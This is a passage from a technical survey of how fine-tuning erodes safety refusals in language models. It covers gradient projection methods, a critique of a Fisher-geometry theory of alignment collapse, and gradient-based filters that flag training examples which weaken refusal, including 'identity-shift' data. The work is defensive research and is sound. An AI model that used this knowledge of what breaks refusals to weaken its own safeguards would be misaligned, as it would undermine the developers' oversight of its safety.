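| GPM | 93.91 | −0.03 | 245 |
| EWC | 89.97 | −0.04 | 645 |
| Replay | 87.24 | −0.11 | 259 |
| A-GEM | 83.56 | −0.14 | 445 |
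| GEM | 83.38 | −0.15 | 1,639 |
| OGD | 82.56 | −0.14 | 1,658 |
| Joint training | 96.70 | – | – |

Replay did better than GEM and A-GEM, which goes against one reason for using GEM. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had avoided training directly on the stored examples because they expected the network to overfit them. EWC also beat OGD here, whereas Farajtabar and colleagues found the reverse, so the ranking depends on the details of the setup.

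On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, GPM had a backward transfer of 0.00. Its average accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 79.6% for joint training. Since the network forgot almost nothing, most of the gap probably came from learning the new tasks less well.

### What projection does not guarantee

A projected step leaves the old loss unchanged only to first order. In the A-GEM example, suppose the old loss has a curvature of 100 in every direction. With a learning rate of 0.001, projection cuts the rise in the old loss from 0.00125 to about 0.0002. With a learning rate of 0.1, it cuts the rise only from 2.6 to 2.25, because nearly all the rise comes from the second-order term. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made OGD worse, as we would expect.

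Even with small steps, projection doesn't prevent interference if the stored gradients go out of date. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that OGD is robust to forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting in which the gradients of the outputs stay fixed during training. In real networks, these gradients change. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2025), in *Dynamic Orthogonal Continual Fine-tuning for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgettings*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on a series of text-classification tasks and repeatedly measured the gradient on the same example. The gradient gradually turned away from its original direction, so a direction stored early on no longer protected the earlier learning.

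Zhang and colleagues' method updates the stored directions during training, using only new data. This assumes that old and new tasks share most of their important directions. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the method reached 77.7% accuracy on a short series of tasks and 73.4% on a long one. O-LoRA, which keeps each task's LoRA matrices at right angles to earlier ones, reached 76.5% and 71.9%. The gains are small, so either outdated directions cause only a small part of the forgetting or the method only partly corrects them.

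GEM and A-GEM recompute the old tasks' gradients at every step, which keeps them current, but they use only a few stored examples. Chaudhry and colleagues measured the most forgetting on any one CIFAR-100 task. It was 0.05 for GEM and 0.15 for A-GEM on the stored examples, but 0.14 and 0.15 on test examples, so most of GEM's advantage disappeared outside its memory. The equivalent risk for refusal is that the model keeps refusing the stored harmful requests but starts to answer others.

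The protected directions also use up capacity. After GPM had learned five unrelated image datasets, 78% of the gradient space was off limits to further training. Once all of it is off limits, the network can't learn anything new. A higher threshold protects old tasks better but uses up the space sooner.

The optimiser can undo the projection too. Adam, which most language-model training uses in some form, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its gradient. If these measures are 3 and 1 in the A-GEM example, the projected gradient (1.5, −1.5) becomes (0.5, −1.5). Its inner product with the old gradient is then −1, the same as before projection.

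In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on eight examples for 60 Adam steps while trying to keep changes out of certain protected directions in the weights. When they projected the gradient before passing it to Adam, 69% of the resulting weight change still fell in the protected directions. When they projected Adam's step instead, none did. The loss on unrelated sentences rose by 13.0 with no projection, by 0.72 when they projected the gradient, and by 0.13 when they projected Adam's step. Projecting both also kept all changes out of the protected directions, but the loss rose by 3.28, so staying out of those directions was not enough to prevent damage.

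### Projection in language models

Applying projection only to the parameters that LoRA trains can make it practical for a language model. *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA* (2026) does this with GEM. In the LoRA example given earlier, this makes each stored gradient 128 times smaller. The method also replaces GEM's exact search for the closest allowed step with two to six rounds of an approximate search.

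Projection has reduced forgetting in language models but not eliminated it. In *Muon-OGD*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) adapted projection to Muon, an optimiser that limits how much each step's weight change can stretch any input. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the TRACE sequence of tasks. Average accuracy was 23.0% with plain fine-tuning, 41.3% with O-LoRA and 49.4% with Muon-OGD, compared with 52.3% for joint training. Backward transfer improved much less, from −8.3 points with plain fine-tuning to −6.2 with O-LoRA and −4.7 with Muon-OGD. Much of the accuracy gain must therefore have come from learning the tasks better in the first place rather than from forgetting less.

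In a separate test on five text-classification tasks with T5-Large, an older language model, Muon-OGD reached 78.9%, compared with 57.8% for replay and 50.3% for EWC. In the MNIST test, by contrast, replay beat GEM, A-GEM and OGD.

These methods protect tasks whose data or gradients the trainer has. Someone who downloads a model usually has neither for its original training. In *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model forgets when its original training is left unprotected. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 15 language tasks. Its accuracy on humanities questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 7.6 points with ordinary LoRA and 6.9 with O-LoRA, which only keeps the new tasks from interfering with one another.

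Their own method has the original model generate artificial text, chosen to expose the knowledge that the next training step would damage most. It then computes a gradient that would keep the fine-tuned model's internal responses to this text close to the original's, and removes any part of the next step that conflicts with that gradient. This reduced the loss on humanities questions to 3.0 points. Some of the improvement comes from a kind of replay, because the method also trains on the artificial text, but projection contributed too. In Qwen3-4B, removing the projection against this gradient increased the loss on science and maths questions from 0.7 to 3.0 points.

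Other methods infer from the weights themselves what the original training made important. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. *OPLoRA* (2025) keeps LoRA's changes away from the strongest directions, and found that models whose updates overlapped less with those directions forgot less. Chavan and colleagues go further with Subspace Tuning, which blocks any change that involves the strongest 99% of either the input or the output directions. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this leaves 41 directions on each side, or 1,681 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

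Fine-tuning still worked under this restriction. Chavan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on science problems with worked reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on tests of earlier abilities by 30 to 40 points. With Subspace Tuning, models with 8 billion parameters or more stayed within about one point of their original scores, and models of every size learned the science task better than with ordinary fine-tuning. In some other subjects, models learned as well as with ordinary fine-tuning only when the protected directions were recalculated every ten steps, which lowered scores on earlier abilities by about 3 to 5 more points.

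The tests of earlier ability covered knowledge, maths, coding and following instructions, but not refusal. Subspace Tuning protects the strongest directions in the weight matrix, without using any examples of the behaviour to be preserved. If refusal depends partly on weaker directions, Subspace Tuning leaves those free to change.

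## Can Fisher geometry predict which fine-tuning will damage safety?

Subspace Tuning uses only the weights to choose which directions to protect. A Fisher matrix computed on safe answers is a more direct guide, because it measures how strongly each change to the weights would alter those answers. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses such a matrix to develop a theory of how harmless training can damage safety even when its first steps avoid the directions that safety depends on. It also uses one to build the Overlap Score, which is meant to tell dangerous fine-tuning from safe fine-tuning. The theory describes a real mechanism but doesn't prove that the damage is inevitable. The score separated most of the datasets tested under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, but not under LoRA.

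### Why a random update should do little harm

Springer and colleagues treat alignment as a set of skills, such as refusing harmful requests or giving accurate medical information. Each skill has a reference distribution of ideal responses. They measure damage to a skill as the fall in the average log-probability that the model assigns to those responses. They assume that the original model matches the reference distribution exactly, which makes the damage equal to the KL divergence between the old and new outputs. By the quadratic rule, a small change d to the parameters then causes damage of about ½dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher matrix for that skill.

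Suppose a model has 3 billion parameters, and its safe behaviour is sensitive to changes in only 100 perpendicular directions, each with a curvature of 100. A step of length 0.1 along one of these directions causes damage of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. If the step is in a random direction instead, on average only 100 parts in 3 billion of its squared length lie in the sensitive directions, so the expected damage is about 0.00000002, which is 30 million times smaller.

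This argument holds only if very few directions are sensitive. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safe behaviour, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. But 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 210 million weights. If safety were equally sensitive to all of them, 3% of a random update's squared length would fall on those weights, which is far from negligible.

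Fine-tuning updates also aren't random, because they come from text in the same language as the safety data and pass through the same layers. If the first gradient has a component of length *a* in the sensitive directions, the parameters move about *a* × *t* along them, where *t* is the learning rate times the number of steps. The damage then grows with *t*². Springer and colleagues call this the first-order regime and regard it as the simple case. Their theory addresses the case where the first gradient almost completely avoids the sensitive directions.

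### The Alignment Instability Condition

The theory applies to a model and a fine-tuning task that together meet what Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition. It uses the eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix, which are its curvatures along a particular set of perpendicular directions. The condition has three parts:

1. The k largest eigenvalues are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε. The k directions that go with the large eigenvalues form the sensitive subspace.
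2. At the start of fine-tuning, the part of the gradient g that lies in the sensitive subspace has a length of at most ε.
3. Let H be the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The part of Hg that lies in the sensitive subspace, multiplied by the square root of the Fisher matrix, has a length of at least γ.

The product Hg describes how the gradient changes as training proceeds. After a short time t, plain gradient descent has moved the parameters by about −tg, so the gradient has changed from g to about g − tHg. Adding up the small steps along the way gives a total movement of

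−tg + ½t²Hg.

The first term avoids the sensitive subspace because of the second part of the condition. The second term enters it because of the third.

A model with two parameters, x and y, both starting at zero, illustrates this. Safety depends only on x, and the safety loss is ½λx², so the Fisher matrix has λ and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The fine-tuning loss is −y + cxy, where c is the cross-curvature, the rate at which the slope for x changes with y. The slopes are cy for x and −1 + cx for y. At the start they are 0 and −1, so the first step changes only y.

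Once y has moved, the slope for x is no longer zero. Early in training y is about t, so the slope for x is about ct, and x drifts to about −½ct². The safety loss is then

½λ × (½ct²)² = λc²t⁴/8.

With λ = 100 and c = 1, the loss is 0.00125 at t = 0.1, 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.32 at t = 0.4, so it grows 16-fold each time the training time doubles.

This is the paper's main prediction, a "quartic" law in which damage grows with the fourth power of training time. However, the corollary wrongly gives the growth as λγ²t⁴, with an extra factor of λ, because γ already includes the Fisher matrix. In the example, Hg is (−c, 0), so γ is c√λ and the correct loss is γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the curvature therefore doubles the damage, but under the corollary's formula it would quadruple the damage. The paper's own proof of the corollary ends at γ²t⁴.

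Springer and colleagues say the quartic law explains sudden safety failures, because the damage stays tiny for a while and then rises steeply. They didn't measure safety during training to test this. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed, compliance had risen 9 points by step 25 of 200, out of an eventual 22. If a quartic law had held for the whole run, only about 0.02% of the rise would have happened by then. This doesn't refute the law, which describes log-probabilities at the very start of training rather than compliance rates over a whole run, but it does suggest that any quartic phase is short.

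### Is the damage inevitable?

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" under their condition, but they also describe it as an intrinsic property of gradient-based fine-tuning. The second claim requires the condition to hold for ordinary fine-tuning, which they did not show. Their experiments examine only the first part of the condition, the small number of large eigenvalues. They did not measure how far the first gradient lies outside the sensitive subspace or how strongly curvature bends the path toward it.

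They describe second-order curvature analysis as computationally prohibitive. That is true of the full Hessian of a large model, but γ requires only the product Hg. A trainer can estimate Hg by taking a tiny step along g, recomputing the gradient on the same data, and dividing the change by the step size. Finding the sensitive subspace is harder because it requires storing many safety gradients.

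The second part of the condition may not hold. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, cites a finding that safety and capability updates are not linearly separable. If so, fine-tuning may enter the sensitive directions from its first step, and curvature is not needed to explain the damage. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues give an explanation without curvature in *finetuning spillover*. They prove that, for models trained with a squared-error loss, the side effects of fine-tuning have a minimum size that depends on how much the directions used by the new examples overlap with those used by other behaviour.

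*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) followed the parameters through benign fine-tuning and found that they drifted further in "danger directions" as safety declined. This result fits the theory and simple first-order overlap equally well. To tell them apart, researchers would need to check whether the drift initially grows in proportion to t or to t².

Early in training, even a small first-order overlap can outweigh the effect of curvature. In the two-parameter example, suppose the first gradient is (−0.1, −1) instead of (0, −1). The movement in x is then about 0.1t − ½t². The first term is larger until t = 0.2, when the two cancel and x is back at zero. The theorem allows for this by subtracting a term proportional to εt from its lower bound on the drift, so it guarantees no drift until t is large enough for the curvature term to exceed the subtracted one. But the theorem also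 assumes that t is small, and no measurement has shown that a real model can meet both conditions.

The assumption that the original model is already optimal also matters, because it means that the safety loss has no slope at the start, so no small change can improve safety. Real models fall short of this. Qwen3 1.7B, one of the two models in the experiments, scored 1.24 for harmfulness before any fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 is harmless. If the safety loss has a slope, fine-tuning can at first make the model safer or less safe, depending on the data. An appendix replaces the assumption with a weaker one that still requires the slope to be zero.

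### When the sensitive directions move

The proof of the quartic law has a more basic gap. It estimates the safety loss with the quadratic rule and subtracts an allowance for the rule's error, which can be as large as a constant times t³. When t is small, t³ is much larger than t⁴ (a hundred times larger at t = 0.01), so the allowance can cancel the whole predicted loss.

This can happen in a model that meets all three parts of the condition. Suppose the model's output follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean √λ(x + ½cy²), and safe behaviour is a mean of zero. The safety loss is then ½λ(x + ½cy²)². The Fisher matrix at the start is the same as before, with λ and 0 on its diagonal, and so is the fine-tuning loss. But the sensitive direction turns as y changes. When fine-tuning moves x to −½ct² and y to t, the two changes cancel in the mean, and the remaining damage grows only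 with the eighth power of t.

If the mean is √λ(x − ½cy²) instead, the direction turns the other way, so the two changes add and the damage is four times that of the original example. The table gives the approximate safety loss at t = 0.4 in all three cases, with λ = 100 and c = 1. The last column shows the loss when gradient projection removes the x component from every step.

| Sensitive direction | Plain gradient descent | Projection off the original direction |
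|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 0.32 | 0 |
| Turns so that the changes cancel | 0.0005 | 0.32 |
| Turns so that the changes add up | 1.28 | 0.32 |

The first row contradicts part of the case against projection. Springer and colleagues argue that projection protects only temporarily, because curvature bends the path back into the sensitive subspace. That would be true if a method corrected only the first step. Orthogonal gradient descent and gradient projection memory correct every step, so the parameters never move along the protected directions, however strongly the loss curves. The remaining problem is that the sensitive directions themselves can change. When they do, projecting off the old ones can leave most of the damage in place, prevent most of it, or cause damage that plain training would have avoided.

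Projecting out the current sensitive direction at each step would keep the safety loss near zero in all three cases, provided the steps were small. Springer and colleagues recommend methods that track the sensitive subspace in this way, but they did not test any projection method.

An appendix extends the quartic law to a moving subspace. The drift must be strong enough to outweigh a term ρt², where ρ reflects how fast the subspace turns. The stated requirement is γ > ρ, but the bound on the drift is (γ/2 − ρ)t² minus smaller terms, so γ must be more than twice ρ. The result therefore guarantees nothing when the subspace turns quickly, which is the case that most threatens projection.

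In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, the most vulnerable directions turned during later training. In language models, Guo and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher in one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. This means sensitivity increased, but the sensitive directions may not have changed.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests how such changes could arise. A layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. Fine-tuning changes W, and it also changes h by changing the earlier layers. To first order, the layer's output changes by ΔWh + WΔh, so protecting W alone does not prevent the change from WΔh. The paper drops a third term, ΔWΔh, because it is second-order, but this term is why a fixed projection can fail. A weight change chosen so that ΔWh = 0 does not affect the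 output for the old input h, but it does affect the output for the new input h + Δh unless ΔWΔh is also zero.

*The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, proposes limiting the total damage rather than blocking directions. Any change d is allowed if ½dᵀFd stays below a chosen limit. The allowed changes form an ellipsoid, narrow along sensitive directions and wide along the others. With values of 100 and 1 on the diagonal of F and a limit of 0.5, the first parameter alone could move by 0.1 and the second alone by 1. Because the limit applies to the whole change since the start of fine-tuning, it also covers drift caused by curvature. But if F comes only from the original model, it can still miss a sensitive direction that turns as the parameters change. In the second row of the table, the projected path never leaves x = 0, so the damage predicted from the original F is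 zero, while the true loss reaches 0.32.

The June 2026 abstract of *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* makes softer claims for the Alignment Instability Condition. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) are four of the researchers behind the February paper, and their abstract reads like a revision of that paper, although the title belongs to different work. They say only that static first-order protection "can fail", and call the Fisher matrix a proxy for the degree of damage. They still describe the three properties as sufficient to guarantee degradation. If their definitions haven't changed, the example in which the changes cancel contradicts that claim.

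### Does safety depend on only a few directions?

To test the first part of their condition, Springer and colleagues computed gradients for each weight matrix separately on 100 safe completions from BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers labelled for safety. A gradient for one matrix can have millions of entries, so they compressed it to 4,096 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix whose entries are +1 or −1. They then averaged ggᵀ over the compressed gradients g to get a 4,096 by 4,096 Fisher matrix for each weight matrix. The eigenvalues fell steeply in every type of weight matrix and at every depth.

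Much of that fall is built into the method. A matrix made from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 are zero for any model and any data. Only the shape of the curve within the first 100 is informative. If the gradients were unrelated and of equal length, those 100 eigenvalues would be similar in size. A steep fall among them shows that the gradients have a lot in common, but not that this is specific to safety.

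Guo and colleagues also used 100 safety inputs, but compared them with 100 science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the first 64 on the safety data and 27% on the science questions. By a standard rule for counting the eigenvalues that matter, the safety matrix had 8 and the science matrix had 11. Both matrices were therefore concentrated in a few directions, the safety matrix more so. Part of the difference may arise because the safety answers were refusals, which are worded more alike than answers to science questions. That would make their gradients more alike.

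Springer and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect few sensitive directions. If the error signals at a layer's outputs lie in a space of r dimensions, the Fisher matrix for that layer has at most r times as many nonzero eigenvalues as the layer has inputs. With r = 10 and a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the limit is 40,960 nonzero eigenvalues. That is far fewer than the 16.8 million weights, but it is ten times the size of the compressed matrix, so the limit can't explain the measured curve.

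The measured matrix also differs from the one in the theory. It is an empirical Fisher, so examples that the model already fits well contribute little. A completion labelled safe may also be an ordinary answer to an ordinary question rather than a refusal, in which case the matrix partly measures how sensitive general conversation is to parameter changes.

### The Overlap Score

To score a fine-tuned model, Springer and colleagues subtract each original weight matrix from the fine-tuned one and compress the difference to 4,096 numbers, the same way they compress the gradients. If u is the compressed change and F is the compressed safety Fisher, the Overlap Score is uᵀFu, which is twice the damage the quadratic rule predicts. They average the score over the weight matrices in each block of the model. Unlike Fisher overlap, the score depends on how far training moved the weights.

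They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Three datasets were benign: conversation summaries (SamSum), 100 random examples from Alpaca, and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. Three were what they call "seemingly benign": risky financial advice, bad medical advice, and Alpaca Top 100, a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. The last, Pure Bad, contained 100 harmful requests with answers that fulfil them.

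They then gave each model 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the average ratings.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| SamSum | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca, 100 at random | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
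| GSM8K, 100 at random | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Pure Bad | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

After full fine-tuning of Llama, harmfulness was 1.38 to 1.77 for benign data, 3.65 to 3.82 for seemingly benign data, and 4.51 for harmful data. The Overlap Score mostly followed this pattern. Financial and medical advice scored about as high as Pure Bad, and the benign datasets scored much lower.

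Alpaca Top 100 was the exception. It raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for a random 100 examples from the same collection, yet its Overlap Score did not clearly stand out from those of the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random compression added too much noise, or that Alpaca's examples are too varied. A good score would be most useful for a dataset like this one, because a person reading the examples could not tell that they were dangerous, as they could with the bad medical advice.

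The groups are less distinct for Qwen. Full fine-tuning on 100 maths problems raised its harmfulness to 3.42, well above the results for the other benign datasets and close to the 3.68 to 3.86 for the seemingly benign data. Springer and colleagues describe the overlap of truly benign data as substantially lower. If the truly benign data includes the maths problems, the overlap score failed to predict most of this damage.

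With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship with harmfulness in either model. Llama's harmfulness ratings ranged from 1.10 to 4.89, so too little variation can't be the reason. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, to the weight matrices, which makes the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. They also suggest that curvature matters more under LoRA. They tested neither explanation. Because LoRA is so widely used, the score's failure with it limits the score's practical value.

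The LoRA results also contradict the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Llama scored 1.10 after training on SamSum or GSM8K, compared with 1.11 before. The paper reports a single rating for each combination and no measure of variation between runs. The large gaps in the table would probably appear again with a different random seed, but small ones, such as that between 3.65 and 3.82, might not.

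None of this tests the curvature mechanism directly. The Overlap Score measures how far the finished update extends into the sensitive directions, so it can't distinguish an update that entered them at the first step from one that drifted there later. Training a model to give bad medical advice may well conflict with safe behaviour from the start, which would place it in the first-order regime.

### Direction or size?

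The Overlap Score depends on both the direction of an update and its size. If F has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, a change of 0.1 in the first parameter gives the same score as a change of 1 in the second. Doubling an update without changing its direction quadruples the score, so a dataset could get a high score simply because it moved the weights further. One way to test for this is to check whether the score predicts harmfulness better than the squared length of the update alone, but Springer and colleagues don't report this comparison.

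The random compression makes the check more important. Compressing two long lists to 4,096 numbers roughly preserves the angle between them, but with a typical error in the cosine of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Positive and negative errors don't cancel once the cosine is squared, so they raise the squared cosine by about 1/4,096 on average. If the true cosine between an update and a safety gradient is 0.005, its square is 0.000025, but the compressed version averages about 0.00027. Roughly nine tenths of the expected score is then compression error.

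That noise is proportional to the squared length of the update, so when an update nearly avoids the safety gradients, the Overlap Score mostly measures the update's size. Dividing the score by the squared length would separate direction from size, and repeating the compression with other random matrices would show how much of the result depends on chance.

Other studies don't settle whether direction adds much. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on general forgetting, one geometric measure did better than the size of the weight changes and another did worse. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) studied three guard models, which check text for harmful content. It found that measures of the structure of a model's internal representations predicted safety more reliably than measures of how far it had moved. One of these measures was called a Fisher score,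 a name that usually refers to how well two classes are separated, not to Fisher information. The paper also describes a protection method that computes a safety subspace from the original model's internal states and keeps it fixed throughout fine-tuning, so the method depends on the sensitive directions not moving much.

### Predicting damage before training

Springer and colleagues present the Overlap Score as a way to assess risk before a model is deployed, without a set of test prompts. But the score is calculated from the finished weight change, so someone has to fine-tune the model first. At that point, they could also test the model on a few hundred harmful requests, which measures its behaviour directly. The score might still detect weakened safety that those requests miss, since it doesn't depend on a judge or on a particular choice of requests, but the experiments didn't test whether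 it does.

Using the first gradient on the new data in place of the weight change would avoid the full training run and could detect first-order overlap. According to the theory, though, the first gradient can look safe in exactly the cases where curvature later causes damage. A short trial run would reflect some of the effect of that curvature, but nobody has shown how long it would need to be.

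Comparing the datasets requires no fine-tuning. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* measured how similarly a model represents its safety-training data and the later fine-tuning data. Models lost more of their safety when the two datasets were very similar, while low similarity reduced the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%. Springer and colleagues cite another paper by the same researchers as evidence that simple similarity measures predict damage poorly. The comparison also requires the original safety data, so usually only the model's developer can make it.

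## Can gradients pick out the training examples that damage safety?

A risk score for each training example would let a developer remove the damaging examples and keep the rest, whereas a score for the whole dataset only lets them accept or reject all of it. Gradients can provide per-example scores because the first-order rule holds for single examples as well as for whole objectives. If an example's gradient has a negative inner product with the gradient of the loss on refusals, a small training step on that example makes refusals less likely. Checking this takes one gradient calculation per example, while measuring the effect directly would take a separate fine-tuning run for each.

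### What to compare each example with

Refusals alone make a poor reference because an aligned model's gradient on them is close to zero. In the logistic model with a refusal rate of 99%, the slope of the loss is −0.01 on a refusal and 0.99 on a harmful answer. The slope of the logit that determines the refusal probability is 1 at any refusal rate. Researchers therefore compare the gradients of training examples with gradients on harmful answers, with gradients of logits, or with the weight changes that longer training produces.

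*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) ranked ordinary Alpaca examples by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful answers and how dissimilar they were to those of refusals of the same requests. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 examples, the attack success rate was 66.5% for the top-ranked examples, 13.0% for random ones and 3.8% for the lowest-ranked. Ranking by the model's internal states instead of gradients gave 71.0% for the top-ranked examples. Some ordinary examples therefore damage safety more than others, so a filter could prevent some of the damage.

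Leaving out the refusals made the gradient ranking unreliable. On Alpaca, the lowest-ranked examples did about as much damage as the highest-ranked (53.1% and 46.6%), and on Dolly they did far more (47.9% and 4.9%). This is likely because a harmful answer and a refusal share much of their gradient when they respond to the same request. Subtracting one similarity from the other removes the shared part.

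In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) need only one harmful request as a reference. For the first word of the model's reply, they subtract the logit for "Sure", which often begins a compliant answer, from the logit for "I", which often begins a refusal. A training example's score is the inner product of this difference's gradient and the example's own gradient, as adjusted by the optimiser. Training moves the weights against the example's gradient, so a high score means that training on the example would push the model toward "Sure". They calculate all the scores on the original, aligned model.

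*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes a method, SQSD, that scores each training example against two weight changes. The danger direction is the change from fine-tuning a copy of the model on 3,000 unsafe examples, and the safety direction is the change from training another copy to prefer safe answers, using 10,000 comparisons. For each weight matrix, SQSD takes the cosine between the example's one-step update and the danger direction, then subtracts the update's cosine with the safety direction. The score is the sum of these differences across the matrices.

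Using cosines keeps short answers from dominating the ranking. The first and last tokens of an answer tend to be hard to predict, and a short answer has few other tokens to lower its average loss, so its gradient is large. In one test without cosines, the top-ranked examples had answers averaging 12 tokens, and the ranking no longer matched how much the examples damaged safety.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) designed the score in *Follow the Gradient* for very large datasets. They group 43,469 unsafe answers into clusters with similar gradients, then score each training example by its similarity to the nearest cluster. To save computation, they calculate gradients only in the last four blocks of layers of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and compress each layer's gradient to 64 numbers.

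### How well the scores sort the data

Hu and colleagues tested their filter, GradShield, on 1,000 conversation summaries to which they had added 100 harmful questions with answers. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on this data with LoRA raised the attack success rate from 4% to 98% without a filter. The rate was 1% with GradShield and 7% with Llama Guard, which classifies examples by their content, so gradients added little when the harm was visible in the text.

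Gradients helped much more with "identity-shift" examples, which weaken refusals without containing anything openly harmful. Over five runs, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 75% with no filter, 53% with Llama Guard and 1% with GradShield, while summary quality was about the same in all three cases. On the openly harmful data, GradShield also reduced the ASR of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from 96–99% to 0–1%. When 90% of the data was harmful, two rounds of filtering still left an ASR of 25%.

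When Hu and colleagues trained a model on benign data alone, its harmfulness stayed near the minimum. There was no damage to prevent, so these results don't show whether GradShield can protect a model's safety during benign fine-tuning.

The SQSD experiments used only ordinary data, from Alpaca and Dolly. The researchers sorted each dataset by score, took five subsets of 1,000 examples from the highest scores to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each subset. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the attack success rates (ASRs) were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%, from the highest-scoring subset to the lowest. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction, the ASR fell at every step in 10 of 12 settings. In any one setting, a random ranking would produce this pattern about once in 120 tries.

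The average gap between the highest- and lowest-scored subsets was 49.9 points. A reward model that rated the safety of each example's text, without using gradients, had a gap of 43.8 points, so the text alone revealed much of the risk. But the reward model put all five subsets in the right order in only one of six settings. The gradient ranking from He and colleagues had an average gap of 6.7 points, and in three of the six settings its lowest-ranked subset did more damage than its highest-ranked one.

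The figure of 10 out of 12 is probably too favourable to SQSD. The method calculates part of its score at a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during a trial fine-tuning run, and a formula ranks the checkpoints by how sensitive they are. In three settings, scores from the top-ranked checkpoint did not consistently predict the damage, so the researchers used a lower-ranked one. The scores then gave the right order in all three. Counting these settings as failures leaves 7 of 12, still far better than chance.

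Reddy and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3, a public post-training collection of 939,343 examples, and trained four models on the rest. Their main test uses an algorithm to optimise text that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to comply. It therefore measures resistance to attack rather than ordinary refusal. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over three runs, for different ways of choosing which 20% to remove.

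| Model | Nothing removed | Random 20% | Language-model judge | He and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 22%, which is the relative fall in Qwen3's ASR, from 47.7% to 37.0%. Refusal rates on harmless requests stayed within four points of those without filtering, so the models did not achieve this by refusing everything. But the paper gives no ASR for the models before training, and Tulu 3 itself contains safety examples. The experiment therefore shows that filtering improves the training mixture, but not how much earlier alignment it preserves.

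### Scoring data before training on it

The scores are most useful if a developer can calculate them before any damage occurs. GradShield's scores allow this because they use only the original model. They separated the planted examples well, but they stop working if that model has already been trained on harmful data. Hu and colleagues nevertheless use the filter only after a first fine-tuned model has failed a safety test. Scoring takes about as long as one pass through the data, which they count as a 25% overhead on a typical four-pass run. But if the first run fails, the total is about nine passes: four for the failed run, one for scoring and up to four for retraining.

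SQSD needs more preparation. A developer must train the two reference copies, run a trial fine-tune, and test the safety of its checkpoints to find a sensitive one. The developer must then compute gradients for each example from two states of the model. The preparation doesn't have to be repeated for every dataset, since a Qwen3 checkpoint from training on Dolly also worked for scoring Alpaca.

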